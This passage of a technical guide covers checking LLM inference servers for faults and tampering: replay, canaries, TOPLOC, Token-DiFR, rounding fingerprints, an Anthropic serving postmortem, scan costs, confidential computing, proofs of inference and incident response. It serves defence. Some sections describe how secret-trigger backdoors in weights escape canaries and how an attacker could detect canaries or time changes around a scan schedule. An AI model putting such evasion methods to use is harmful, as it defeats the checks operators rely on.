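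In the third procedure, replay, the operator takes a random sample of requests that the server has already answered and repeats them on a trusted machine. This tests the inputs customers send, but it requires storing their text, which privacy rules may limit. The operator should record each request as it arrives, because if malicious code alters the text before it is recorded, the trusted machine will receive the same altered text and its output will match the server's. Replay also cannot detect a fault in the weights, because both machines use the same weights.

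All three procedures can compare tokens, the probabilities behind them, or activations, which are the numbers that a layer passes to the next one:

| What to record | Approximate size per token | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| tokens | 4 bytes | errors too small to change the chosen token |
| the 20 highest probabilities | 120 bytes | errors in choosing a token from the probabilities |
| all activations of the last layer | 16 KB, if the layer has 8,192 16-bit values | errors in any step after that layer |

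### Why identical requests get different answers

For each position in an answer, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. At a setting called temperature zero, the server always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. But when Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 said the physicist Richard Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

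The cause was the batch size, which can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. A server processes requests together if they arrive at about the same time, so a user who repeats a request cannot control the batch size.

Most of these differences are harmless. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that recognised a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348 on an Intel processor and 0.98742346 on an AMD one. On a picture for which two classes were almost tied, the same kind of difference changed the label from "shirt" to "coat". Such near-ties occur regularly in language models, and once one token differs, the model continues from different text.

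Batch-invariant kernels prevent this by splitting each sum the same way for every batch size. They have to replace the ordinary kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation (a step that rescales the activations). They are slower because they can't adapt to small batches as ordinary kernels do, by dividing each long sum among GPU units that would otherwise be idle. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones.

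LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program, with an average slowdown of about 34%. vLLM, another serving program, has also added a batch-invariant mode. With such a mode, an operator can compare canaries and replays bit for bit if the trusted machine has the same type of GPU and the same software. Without such a mode, or across different hardware, the comparison needs a tolerance for small numerical differences.

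### Replaying an answer without generating it again

A replay can avoid diverging text. The verifier gives the trusted model the prompt and the server's whole answer at once, and the model computes its scores for every position in a single pass. The scores at each position are based on the preceding words the server wrote, so a near-tie at one position doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison. The pass is also faster than writing a new answer, because the GPU can process all the positions in parallel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that this kind of processing often handles three to five times as many tokens per second.

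Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed their method for customers who rent a model from a provider they don't trust, but an operator can use it to check its own servers. It compares activations, which are too large to store in full. Saving the last layer's activations for 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. TOPLOC saves much less:

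1. Once every 32 tokens, the server finds the 128 largest activations in the last layer.
2. It stores their positions and values together as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes.
3. The verifier replays the answer and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. It puts their positions into the polynomial and compares the results with its own values.

To see how the polynomial works, suppose the two largest activations are 10 at position 3 and 14 at position 5. Both points lie on the line *y* = 2*x* + 4, so the server only has to store 2 and 4. A verifier that also finds a large value at position 3 puts 3 into the formula and gets 10. If the verifier's large values are at other positions, the formula gives numbers that don't match them. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points and uses whole-number arithmetic to avoid further rounding.

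The method uses large activations because rounding affects them least. Small activations are often what remains after large numbers nearly cancel.

For 16-bit models, TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent. It also limits the average and median differences in the remaining digits. Ong and colleagues tested these limits on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and found no false alarms or missed changes. Honest servers with different GPUs and attention kernels produced at most 28 wrong exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to always praise tacos, produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

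Saving the data took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model on computers belonging to many different people, used TOPLOC to check those computers' work. The verifier ran up to 100 times as fast as the original generation, and checking only a random sample could save more time. Nobody knew in advance which answers the verifier would check, so cheating on any of them was risky.

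TOPLOC's perfect score applies only to the changes Ong and colleagues tested. They expect slight changes to a prompt or to the weights to be much harder to detect. The margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was also small. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed limits failed to detect quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory).

TOPLOC also can't show that the genuine model wrote the text. A dishonest provider could write an answer with a cheap model, run it through the genuine model once and save the correct activations. TOPLOC also wouldn't detect a bug in the step that chooses tokens, because the activations would still be correct for the text that came out.

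### Checking the choice of token

Token-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, does check that step. Above temperature zero, a server chooses tokens partly at random, but its random numbers come from a formula that always gives the same sequence for the same starting number, or seed. For each token, many serving programs multiply a random number by the temperature and add the result to the token's score, then choose the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce those random numbers, so rounding is the only legitimate reason for the server to choose a different token.

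Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "cat" and 7.29 for "dog", and the server chose "dog". The difference is only 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the total for "dog" were 4.00, the difference would be 3.31, which is much more suspicious. Token-DiFR averages the differences over many tokens, after limiting extreme ones so that no single difference dominates the average. In the tests, more than 98% of an honest server's tokens matched the verifier's exactly.

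Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of them, when the honest servers used a mixture of GPU types. A value of 1 means perfect separation of honest and faulty servers, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the false alarm rate is at most 1%:

| Change to the server | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
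|---|---|---|---|
| wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method missed the temperature change because variation between the honest GPUs hid it. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. Matching the server closely therefore helps a verifier detect changes, although two identical systems are also more likely to share a fault.

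The researchers also simulated a bug that made the server choose at random among the most likely tokens (two or more) 1% of the time. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a score averaged over all tokens missed the bug when the choice was between two tokens. A score that counted only the rarest, largest differences detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. It makes sense to calculate both scores, since they use the same data.

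Their second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses activations into a few numbers using a random matrix that the server and verifier share. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, and it generally required 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it can't check how the server chose its tokens.

Token-DiFR adds no work for the server, but the verifier needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact rules for choosing tokens. Customers don't need the seed if they send requests at temperature zero. Testing this way finds honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for those requests. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

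They also tried the method on five companies that offered the model Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explained much of their difference. A high score therefore shows that a server differs from the reference, but not that anything is wrong with it.

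Cryptographic proofs of a computation would remove this statistical uncertainty, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system, zkLLM, would take about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) instead aims for an exact match by reproducing the server's order of additions.

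### Rounding as a fingerprint

The small differences that complicate these comparisons can also identify the system that produced a result. In *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) ran three image classifiers on nine machines with the same version of the TensorFlow framework. Each classifier's results fell into four to six groups, and the results within a group were identical to the bit. Two machines with Intel Skylake processors always matched, although one was in Google's cloud and the other in Amazon's.

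The 2023 study covered 75 combinations of hardware and found up to 26 different results for one input. Results varied between processors mainly because of differences in their vector instructions, which add several numbers at once, but also because of differences in the number of cores. Each of the 11 GPU systems gave results that no other system gave.

An operator can save the exact bits of each canary's result for every type of server. If a server's bits change after months of stability and nobody has updated it, the process may have loaded a different numerical library. The change doesn't prove an attack, since a cloud provider might have moved the server to another processor, but it is a reason to look at the memory map.

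Fingerprints aren't always stable. Schlögl and colleagues ran one classifier 33 times on a single NVIDIA P100 and got four different results. Before each run, TensorFlow timed several algorithms for convolution, the main operation in these classifiers, and chose the fastest, so small variations in timing changed the choice. Operators have to turn off this kind of tuning before they can rely on a fingerprint.

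A fingerprint can be detected even if the server returns only a label. Schlögl and colleagues adjusted pictures until two classes were almost tied, so the label depended on the processor. This worked for 48%, 12% and 3% of the pictures in three datasets. *iNNformant* (2021) suggests using such pictures to check that a customer runs a licensed model only on the permitted type of processor.

### Three faults at Anthropic

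Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how hard it can be to notice bad output without a precise reference. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three unrelated faults made some of Claude's answers worse:

| Fault | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | fix released from 4 September, complete by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
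| unsuitable tokens given high probability | 25 August | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| likeliest token sometimes dropped | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers meant for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among servers made the problem much worse, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

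A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the second fault. A feature meant to improve speed occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some programs the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero and added a workaround. Engineers later found a mismatch in precision that caused this. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit precision, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most likely. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround.

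But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model settings the compiled version returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU, a difference that a cross-backend comparison can reveal.

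Anthropic's tests missed all three faults. The company had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not change its benchmark score, and the scores vary anyway. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

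Anthropic has since switched to an exact but slightly slower method for finding the most likely tokens, and does more of the calculation in 32-bit arithmetic. It added a test for unexpected characters before each release and developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

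A replay with Token-DiFR would probably have detected the second and third faults, because a Thai word in an English answer, or the loss of the most likely token, causes a large difference from the reference. It is less certain that a replay would have detected the routing fault, because the outputs could have matched if the replay had used the settings of the server that handled the request instead of the server that should have handled it.

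### How many canaries are enough

Suppose a fault affects a random share *p* of inputs and always changes the result visibly. The chance that one canary misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent canaries all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To detect the fault with 95% probability, the operator needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 299 canaries for a fault that affects 1% of inputs and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1%. For rare faults, the number is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

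The number of canaries needed grows quickly as a fault affects fewer requests. When Anthropic's routing fault peaked at 16% of requests, 18 canaries would have been enough to detect it, but at the original 0.8% it would have taken 373. On Google's cloud platform, where the fault affected less than 0.0004% of requests, it would have taken at least about 750,000. These are low estimates, because many answers from the wrong servers may have looked normal.

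The canaries also have to be independent. Sending all 373 in one conversation would have tested little, because Anthropic's system tended to keep a conversation on the same server. If a fault depends on the text of the request, repeating the same 299 prompts every day doesn't improve the odds of catching it, because prompts that miss it one day will miss it the next. The operator should therefore add new prompts regularly. If the fault occurs at random regardless of the text, old prompts work as well as new ones.

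### Why canaries don't find secret triggers

The calculation fails for a deliberate change that acts only on a secret trigger, such as the compiler backdoors described in "Checking that a binary matches its source", because the change affects practically no ordinary inputs. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could be any of 10¹⁵ sequences. A million canaries, each containing a thousand random sequences, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

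An attacker who knows the canaries can alter the software to recognise them and return the saved answers, while treating all other requests differently. Canaries should therefore look like ordinary requests, and the operator should keep them secret and replace them often.

Replay is more useful here, because the attacker has to send the trigger to benefit from it. If the operator replays a random 1% of requests, a trigger used once has a 1% chance of being replayed, and a trigger used 299 times has a 95% chance of being replayed at least once. But replay exposes the backdoor only if the trusted machine doesn't contain it too. If the backdoor is in the weights and both machines load the same file, they will give the same malicious answer.

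## What continuous checking costs

An operator runs the checks on packages and builds once per release, but checks on a live server use memory bandwidth, processor time or a share of its requests for as long as it runs. For the example server, most of this overhead depends on how much data a check reads and how fast the hardware can read and hash it.

### Scanning the weights

Suppose the server's eight GPUs are H100s, each holding 17.5 GB of weights. The H100 has up to 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to NVIDIA's specification, so reading the weights once takes at least 5.2 ms. One pass a minute uses about 0.009% of each GPU's time. Each GPU already reads all its weights every time it generates a token for each request in a batch, so a pass adds about as much memory traffic as generating one more token per request.

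Hashing is slower than reading. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that hashes large amounts of data on an RTX PRO 6000 GPU with BLAKE3, a fast cryptographic hash. Its timings imply a speed of roughly 1 TB/s, at which a pass over 17.5 GB would take 17.5 ms. An H100 may be slower, but even at a tenth of that speed, one pass per minute would take only 0.3% of the GPU's time.

The checker can also copy the weights to the CPU and hash them there, so that the result doesn't depend on a GPU kernel. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured 51.6 GB/s for ordinary copies to a B200, a newer GPU. If copies from the GPU are as fast, copying 17.5 GB takes 0.34 seconds. Hashing that data with SHA-256 on one core takes much longer, 8.75 seconds per GPU at the earlier estimate of 2 GB/s.

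| Where the checker hashes the weights | Time per pass | Cost of one pass a minute |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, limited only by memory | 5.2 ms | 0.009% of each GPU |
| GPU, at 1 TB/s | 17.5 ms | 0.03% of each GPU |
| GPU, at 100 GB/s | 175 ms | 0.3% of each GPU |
| CPU, at 2 GB/s per core | 8.75 s per GPU, plus copying | 1.2 cores for the whole server |

The CPU figure assumes a processor with special instructions for SHA-256. CryptoHives' *Windows X64 AMD Ryzen 5 7600X Hash Benchmarks* show that hashing is about 4.5 times as fast with these instructions, so a processor without them would need more than five cores.

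In confidential mode, Asad and Grunseid measured copy speeds of about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, so copying one GPU's weights would take between 1.75 and 5 seconds. One CPU core per GPU handles the encryption, and the server also needs that core to collect each new token, so a long copy could delay answers. Copying 1 MB at a time reduces the speed to 7.2 GB/s, but each piece occupies the link for only about 0.14 ms. A reasonable compromise is to hash on the GPU every minute and on the CPU every hour.

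### Scanning the libraries

If the server has 4 GB of library code in CPU memory, one core can hash it in two seconds. Hashing it every minute takes 3.3% of that core's time, or about 15% without the SHA-256 instructions. These figures are probably high, because much of NVIDIA's libraries is GPU code that the CPU never executes.

With one process per GPU, reading the libraries separately through all eight processes would raise CPU use to 27% of a core. The checker can avoid most of this because the processes normally share one copy of each code page. It can hash the shared copy once, then use `/proc/<pid>/smaps` to see how much of each library a process holds as private, modified pages. Code ranges should normally have none, so the checker needs to read separately only the ranges that do.

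The reference values take little space. One 32-byte hash for every 4,096-byte page comes to 31 MB for the libraries. For the weights, one hash per megabyte takes 560 KB per GPU and still shows roughly where a change occurred.

### How often to scan

Suppose the checker reads every page once every *T* seconds, in a fixed order. It detects a lasting change the next time it reads the affected page, which is between 0 and *T* seconds after the change begins, and *T*/2 on average. If a change lasts only *d* seconds, with *d* less than *T*, the probability that a reading falls within that time is *d*/*T*. With one pass a minute, the checker has an 8% chance of catching a five-second change. A pass every ten seconds raises this to 50% but requires six times as much reading.

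These figures are the same whether the checker reads everything in one burst or spreads the work over the minute. Spreading it out avoids a pause and means reading about 292 MB per second from each GPU.

The formula assumes that the change is unrelated to the schedule. An attacker who knows the order could restore a page just before its reading and alter it again afterwards. The checker can make this harder by shuffling the order for each pass, or by choosing every page independently at random. All three methods in the table read the same amount of data:

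| Method | Average delay | Longest delay | Catches a change lasting *T*/10 | Catches a change lasting *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed order | 0.50 *T* | *T* | 10% | 100% |
| new order for each pass | 0.58 *T* | 2*T* | 10% | 83% |
| independent random pages | *T* | no limit | 9.5% | 63% |

Independent sampling is the slowest because it reads some pages several times before it reaches others. After 3*T* seconds it still has a 5% chance of having missed a single altered page. Its advantage is that an attacker can never assume that a page the checker has just read is safe to alter. Shuffled passes lose much less speed and are usually the better choice.

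Detection time also depends on how many pages were altered. If someone replaces a library and 100 pages change, independent sampling at this rate finds one of them after *T*/100 on average, or 0.6 seconds when *T* is one minute. Full passes matter most for a single flipped bit, which alters only one page.

### What confidential computing adds

Unlike a scan, confidential computing affects every request. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without it on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. The GPUs' arithmetic was as fast as before, but communication was slower in three places:

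- **Commands to the GPU.** Each command from the CPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands per generation step, which added 2.28 ms to a step of 4.51 ms. Recording the whole step in advance as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can start with one command, removes most of this delay.
- **Copies between CPU and GPU.** The slower copies matter mainly when the server loads a model. But in some serving software, the GPU also has to wait while the CPU collects each new token.
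- **Traffic between GPUs.** Encryption reduced the bandwidth by 10% to 18%.

The effect on throughput depended heavily on the model, the software and the number of simultaneous requests:

| Model and software | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 1 | 16 to 64 | 34% rising to 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, standard SGLang | 1 | 16 to 64 | 2.8% falling to 1.7% |
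| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | 1 to 32 | less than 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 8 to 128 | almost none, rising to 5.4% |

Nemotron's loss fell because a larger batch spreads the fixed delays over more requests. With eight GPUs, a larger batch also increases the share of time spent on encrypted traffic between them. The loss also depended on answer length. For MiniMax with 32 simultaneous requests, it was about 14% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token ones. The authors work at Confidential.ai, so independent measurements of the patched software would be useful.

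Results on an H100 were less encouraging. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that confidential computing made users wait 22% longer for the first token from Mistral-7B and 28% longer from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and reduced total throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%, respectively. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure.) The larger model's throughput also peaked at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 on the unprotected server. The researchers didn't trace the cause, but the B200 results suggest that better software settings might recover some of the loss.

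Neither benchmark includes the time needed for attestation. That time depends on the number of verifiers and how often they request attestation, so an operator has to measure it separately.

Confidential mode also disables CUDA's tracing functions so that they can't leak protected data. As a result, the operator probably can't use PyTorch's profiler to list the kernels that run during a request on the live server, but can still do so on an unprotected test server.

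### Proving every step

A cryptographic proof of inference lets an outsider check an answer without having the weights or trusting the provider's hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a hash tree. For each answer, it proves that the values inside the computation satisfy the model's equations. The verifier tests those equations at random points, a method related to Freivalds' check of a single matrix product.

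In 2025, proofs were practical only for very small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved an inference by GPT-2, a model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues report that another system from 2025 needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. Systems that run on CPUs were still slow in 2026. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2 and 526 seconds for the large version, using 32 CPU threads.

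GPU systems have improved much faster:

| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | A100 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens, with one output token each | 223 s | H100 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | RTX PRO 6000 |

The zkLLM figure from Solberg also shows that Ong and colleagues' estimate of 23 days for a 2,000-token answer is far too high. For every token, they counted the 986 seconds it takes to commit to the weights, but zkLLM commits to a model only once and can prove a whole sequence together.

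Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the model's weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving with it takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. For a single prompt, *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites 58.8 seconds to prove the next token and about 21 seconds to verify it. Batching 24 prompts reduces the proving time to about nine seconds per prompt.

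Solberg's Sable covers the whole answer, including the choice of each token. Proving took 50 times as long as generating the answer and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The proof was 135 MiB, and one CPU core could check it in 19 seconds. At the same speed per parameter and token, 4,096 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 200 seconds, although Solberg tested nothing that large.

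Sable's proof applies only to an integer version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. About 19,000 proofs would also reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Methods that require less computation give up part of the guarantee. Song's system leaves the serving software unchanged and proves only random samples of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass, but Song argues that common ways of cheating, such as substituting a smaller model, affect nearly all of the computation. Reducing the share that could be skipped to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much proving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a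 method that records a whole computation in 5.8 ms and reveals only a few values to the verifier, but it relies on different models having clearly different internal values.

Merbaum and colleagues have the customer do the checking instead. Their server sends the result of every matrix product, and the customer's computer checks them and repeats the smaller operations in between. This adds almost nothing to the server's computation. A laptop could check Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens per second, but it needed a fast connection (1 Gb/s in the tests) and a model with public weights.

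### Three budgets

The table lists these estimates alongside the measurements from earlier sections. It leaves out BitShield, which adds 2.47% on average according to Chen and colleagues, because the example server doesn't run a standalone executable. The figures for the canaries are based on the assumption that answers are 200 tokens long and the server generates 30 tokens per second for each of 64 simultaneous requests.

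| Check | Added latency | Throughput or computing | Extra memory | Detection delay | Fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hash libraries every minute | negligible | 3% of one core | 31 MB | 30 s on average | altered CPU code |
| hash weights on the GPU every minute | up to 18 ms per pass | 0.03% | under 1 MB per GPU | 30 s on average | altered weights |
| hash weights on the CPU every hour | negligible without encryption | 2% of one core | under 1 MB per GPU | 30 min on average | altered weights, even if the GPU's hashing code is faulty |
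| error-correcting memory (A6000) | 3–10% | 3–10% | 6.5% | next read | single bit flips |
| ABFT | 6–13% | 6–13% | a few MB per GPU | same multiplication | wrong matrix products |
| 299 canaries a day | negligible | 0.04% | saved answers | up to a day | faults that affect at least 1% of inputs |
| replay 1% of answers | 0.26 ms per token with TOPLOC | up to 1% | a second copy of the model | 299 affected answers, for 95% detection | faults absent from the trusted machine |
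| confidential computing with attestation | 22–28% to the first token (H100) | 2–18% in most tests, up to 39% | 0.7 GB per B200 | next attestation | unapproved software at startup |
| Sable proof of every answer | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | about 50 times as much | 37 GiB on the GPU, 101 GiB on the host | when someone verifies the proof | any departure from the committed integer model |

A small deployment with one server can run the three hash scans and a daily set of canaries using less than 0.1% of the GPUs' time and about 5% of one CPU core. Error correction is already on by default in an H100. These checks cover altered files in memory and common faults in the output, but a GPU that makes rare mistakes could go unnoticed for months. Running ABFT for one day a month would give the operator some chance of finding it, with an average overhead of 0.2% to 0.4%.

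At the rate AEGIS found in training, a large provider with 1,000 such servers, or 8,000 GPUs, would have a silent error about every ten days. Running ABFT on every server all the time would use the capacity of 60 to 130 servers. Running it on a different 5% of them each day would use three to seven and check every server within 20 days. Replaying 1% of all answers would use up to ten more, or fewer if most of the work is generating text. Together with the hash scans, the rotating ABFT checks and the replays would use between 0.5% and 2% of the provider's capacity.

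A service that must convince outsiders can't rely on its own scans, because customers have no reason to believe the results. Confidential computing with attestation has the lowest overhead of the general options, at about 4% on well-configured B200s or 15% to 18% on the H100 that Wang and colleagues tested. Customers must still trust the hardware and whoever has physical access to it.

If the weights are public, the service can also offer proofs for a random sample of its answers. Proving one answer in 1,000 adds about 5% to the computing. The auditor must choose the sample after the provider has fixed its answers, and treat a missing proof as a failure. If the provider cheats on 1% of answers, 299 proofs give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. At Sable's price for 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, the 299 proofs would cost about $19.

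## Handling an alarm

Frequent checks raise alarms even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a provider checks each of 1,000 servers once a minute for 30 days, which makes 43.2 million checks. If a healthy server fails one check in a million, the provider will get about 43 false alarms. If one real fault also raises a single alarm, only about 2% of the 44 alarms are real.

Rebuilding a server after every alarm would be unnecessary nearly every time, but ignoring the alarms would mean missing the real fault. Official US guidance, NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), recommends considering known false positives before declaring an incident.

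Random false alarms rarely hit the same server many times. If 43 false alarms fall at random on 1,000 servers, there is about a 60% chance that some server gets two, but only about a 1% chance that some server gets three. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* therefore recommends taking a GPU out of service after repeated faults rather than a single one, and comparing its fault rate with the rest of the fleet's.

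Google applies similar reasoning to Linux kernel crashes. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a defect usually affects one processor core, whereas a software bug tends to crash the same function repeatedly. Google might therefore suspect a core if a machine crashes at least five times in 30 days, in at least three different functions, with 80% of the crashes on that core. Further tests confirmed that more than 70% of the cores found this way corrupted data. Fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained uncertain.

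The hash of unchanged code doesn't vary by chance, so even a single mismatch is worth investigating, although the cause is often an update that nobody recorded.

### Saving the evidence

A restart can erase the only evidence, because it clears the page cache and the GPU's memory. The operator should stop sending requests to the server but leave its processes running. The operator should also turn off automatic restarts, since many cluster managers restart a program that fails a health check.

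NCCIC, a US government cybersecurity centre, likewise advises against turning off a computer that may be compromised. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, warns against installing patches or running antivirus software before collecting evidence. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, recommend starting with whatever will disappear soonest. On the example server, a sensible order is:

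1. the failed result, with its input, batch size and kernel settings
2. each process's memory map, starting environment and code pages
3. the affected weights in GPU memory, and the GPU's error counts
4. an image of the host's memory
5. a copy of the disk and the logs.

A program can save the first three automatically after every alarm. An image of 1 TB of memory takes more than eight minutes to save at 2 GB/s, so the operator can first rule out an obvious harmless cause, as long as the server keeps running. All of this should go to another machine with restricted access, because memory contains customers' requests and secret keys.

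The collecting program shouldn't use the server's own Python installation, because malware can hide in Python's startup hooks. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique.

Official and academic advice differs on whether to disconnect the server from the network before or after saving its memory. NCCIC recommends saving memory first, because a sudden disconnection can warn an attacker. Portland State University's *Incident Response* recommends isolating the machine first. The better choice depends on what the server is doing. If it is sending data to an unknown address, the operator should disconnect it immediately, because more secrets could leak in the meantime. If the only symptom is a wrong matrix product, there is time to save memory first.

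Some of the work has to happen before any alarm. The *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tell government bodies to record in advance what normal activity looks like and to set up ways to collect evidence. CISA (2020) also recommends keeping critical logs for at least a year.

### The diagnostic order

With the evidence safe, the operator can start with the commonest and cheapest explanation:

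1. **Look for an update.** Check the deployment records, and compare the new hash with the publisher's. If many servers changed at the same time, an update is likely.
2. **Compare three copies of the library**, from the process's memory, the page cache and the disk.
3. **Repeat the failed computation on the same machine**, with the same input and settings.
4. **Repeat it on another machine**, first one of the same type and then one with an independent implementation.
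5. **Suspect tampering** if a change to code or weights still has no explanation.

A match with the publisher's hash in step 1 shows where the file came from but not that it is safe, since the malicious LiteLLM packages had matching hashes too. The operator still has to find out who installed the update and why nobody recorded it.

### Three copies of one library

An ordinary read of a library file returns the copy in the page cache. A direct read, which Linux supports for most files, bypasses the cache and reads the copy on disk. A third copy is in the process's memory. The operator compares the code pages in each copy with the reference value, starting with the process and the cache because those copies can disappear.

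| Process | Page cache | Disk | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | matches | the library is intact; check the hardware, GPU code and settings |
| differs | differs | matches | a memory error, Rowhammer or a flaw such as Copy Fail changed the cached page |
| differs | matches | matches | the process still runs an older file, or something changed its private copy |
| differs | differs | differs | an unrecorded update, or tampering with the file |
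| matches | differs | differs | someone replaced the file after the process loaded it |
| matches | matches | differs | a disk fault, or a write that bypassed the file system |

In the last two cases, the server is still running the correct code, but a restart would load the changed file.

The second pattern deserves particular attention because it is unusual. When a program edits a file normally, Linux marks the cached page as modified and usually writes it to disk before a direct read, so the two copies agree. Copy Fail leaves the page unmarked, so the copies stay different.

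Comparing the altered page with a trusted copy also helps show whether the change was deliberate. A new sequence of instructions almost certainly was. A single flipped bit is more likely to be a memory error, but the FrameFlip attack also needed only one, so the bit's position matters. A flip in a branch of the matrix-multiplication code is more suspicious than one in a function the server never calls.

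This comparison has three pitfalls:

- The altered page may leave the cache before the operator looks, so a second check that finds nothing doesn't prove that the first alarm was false.
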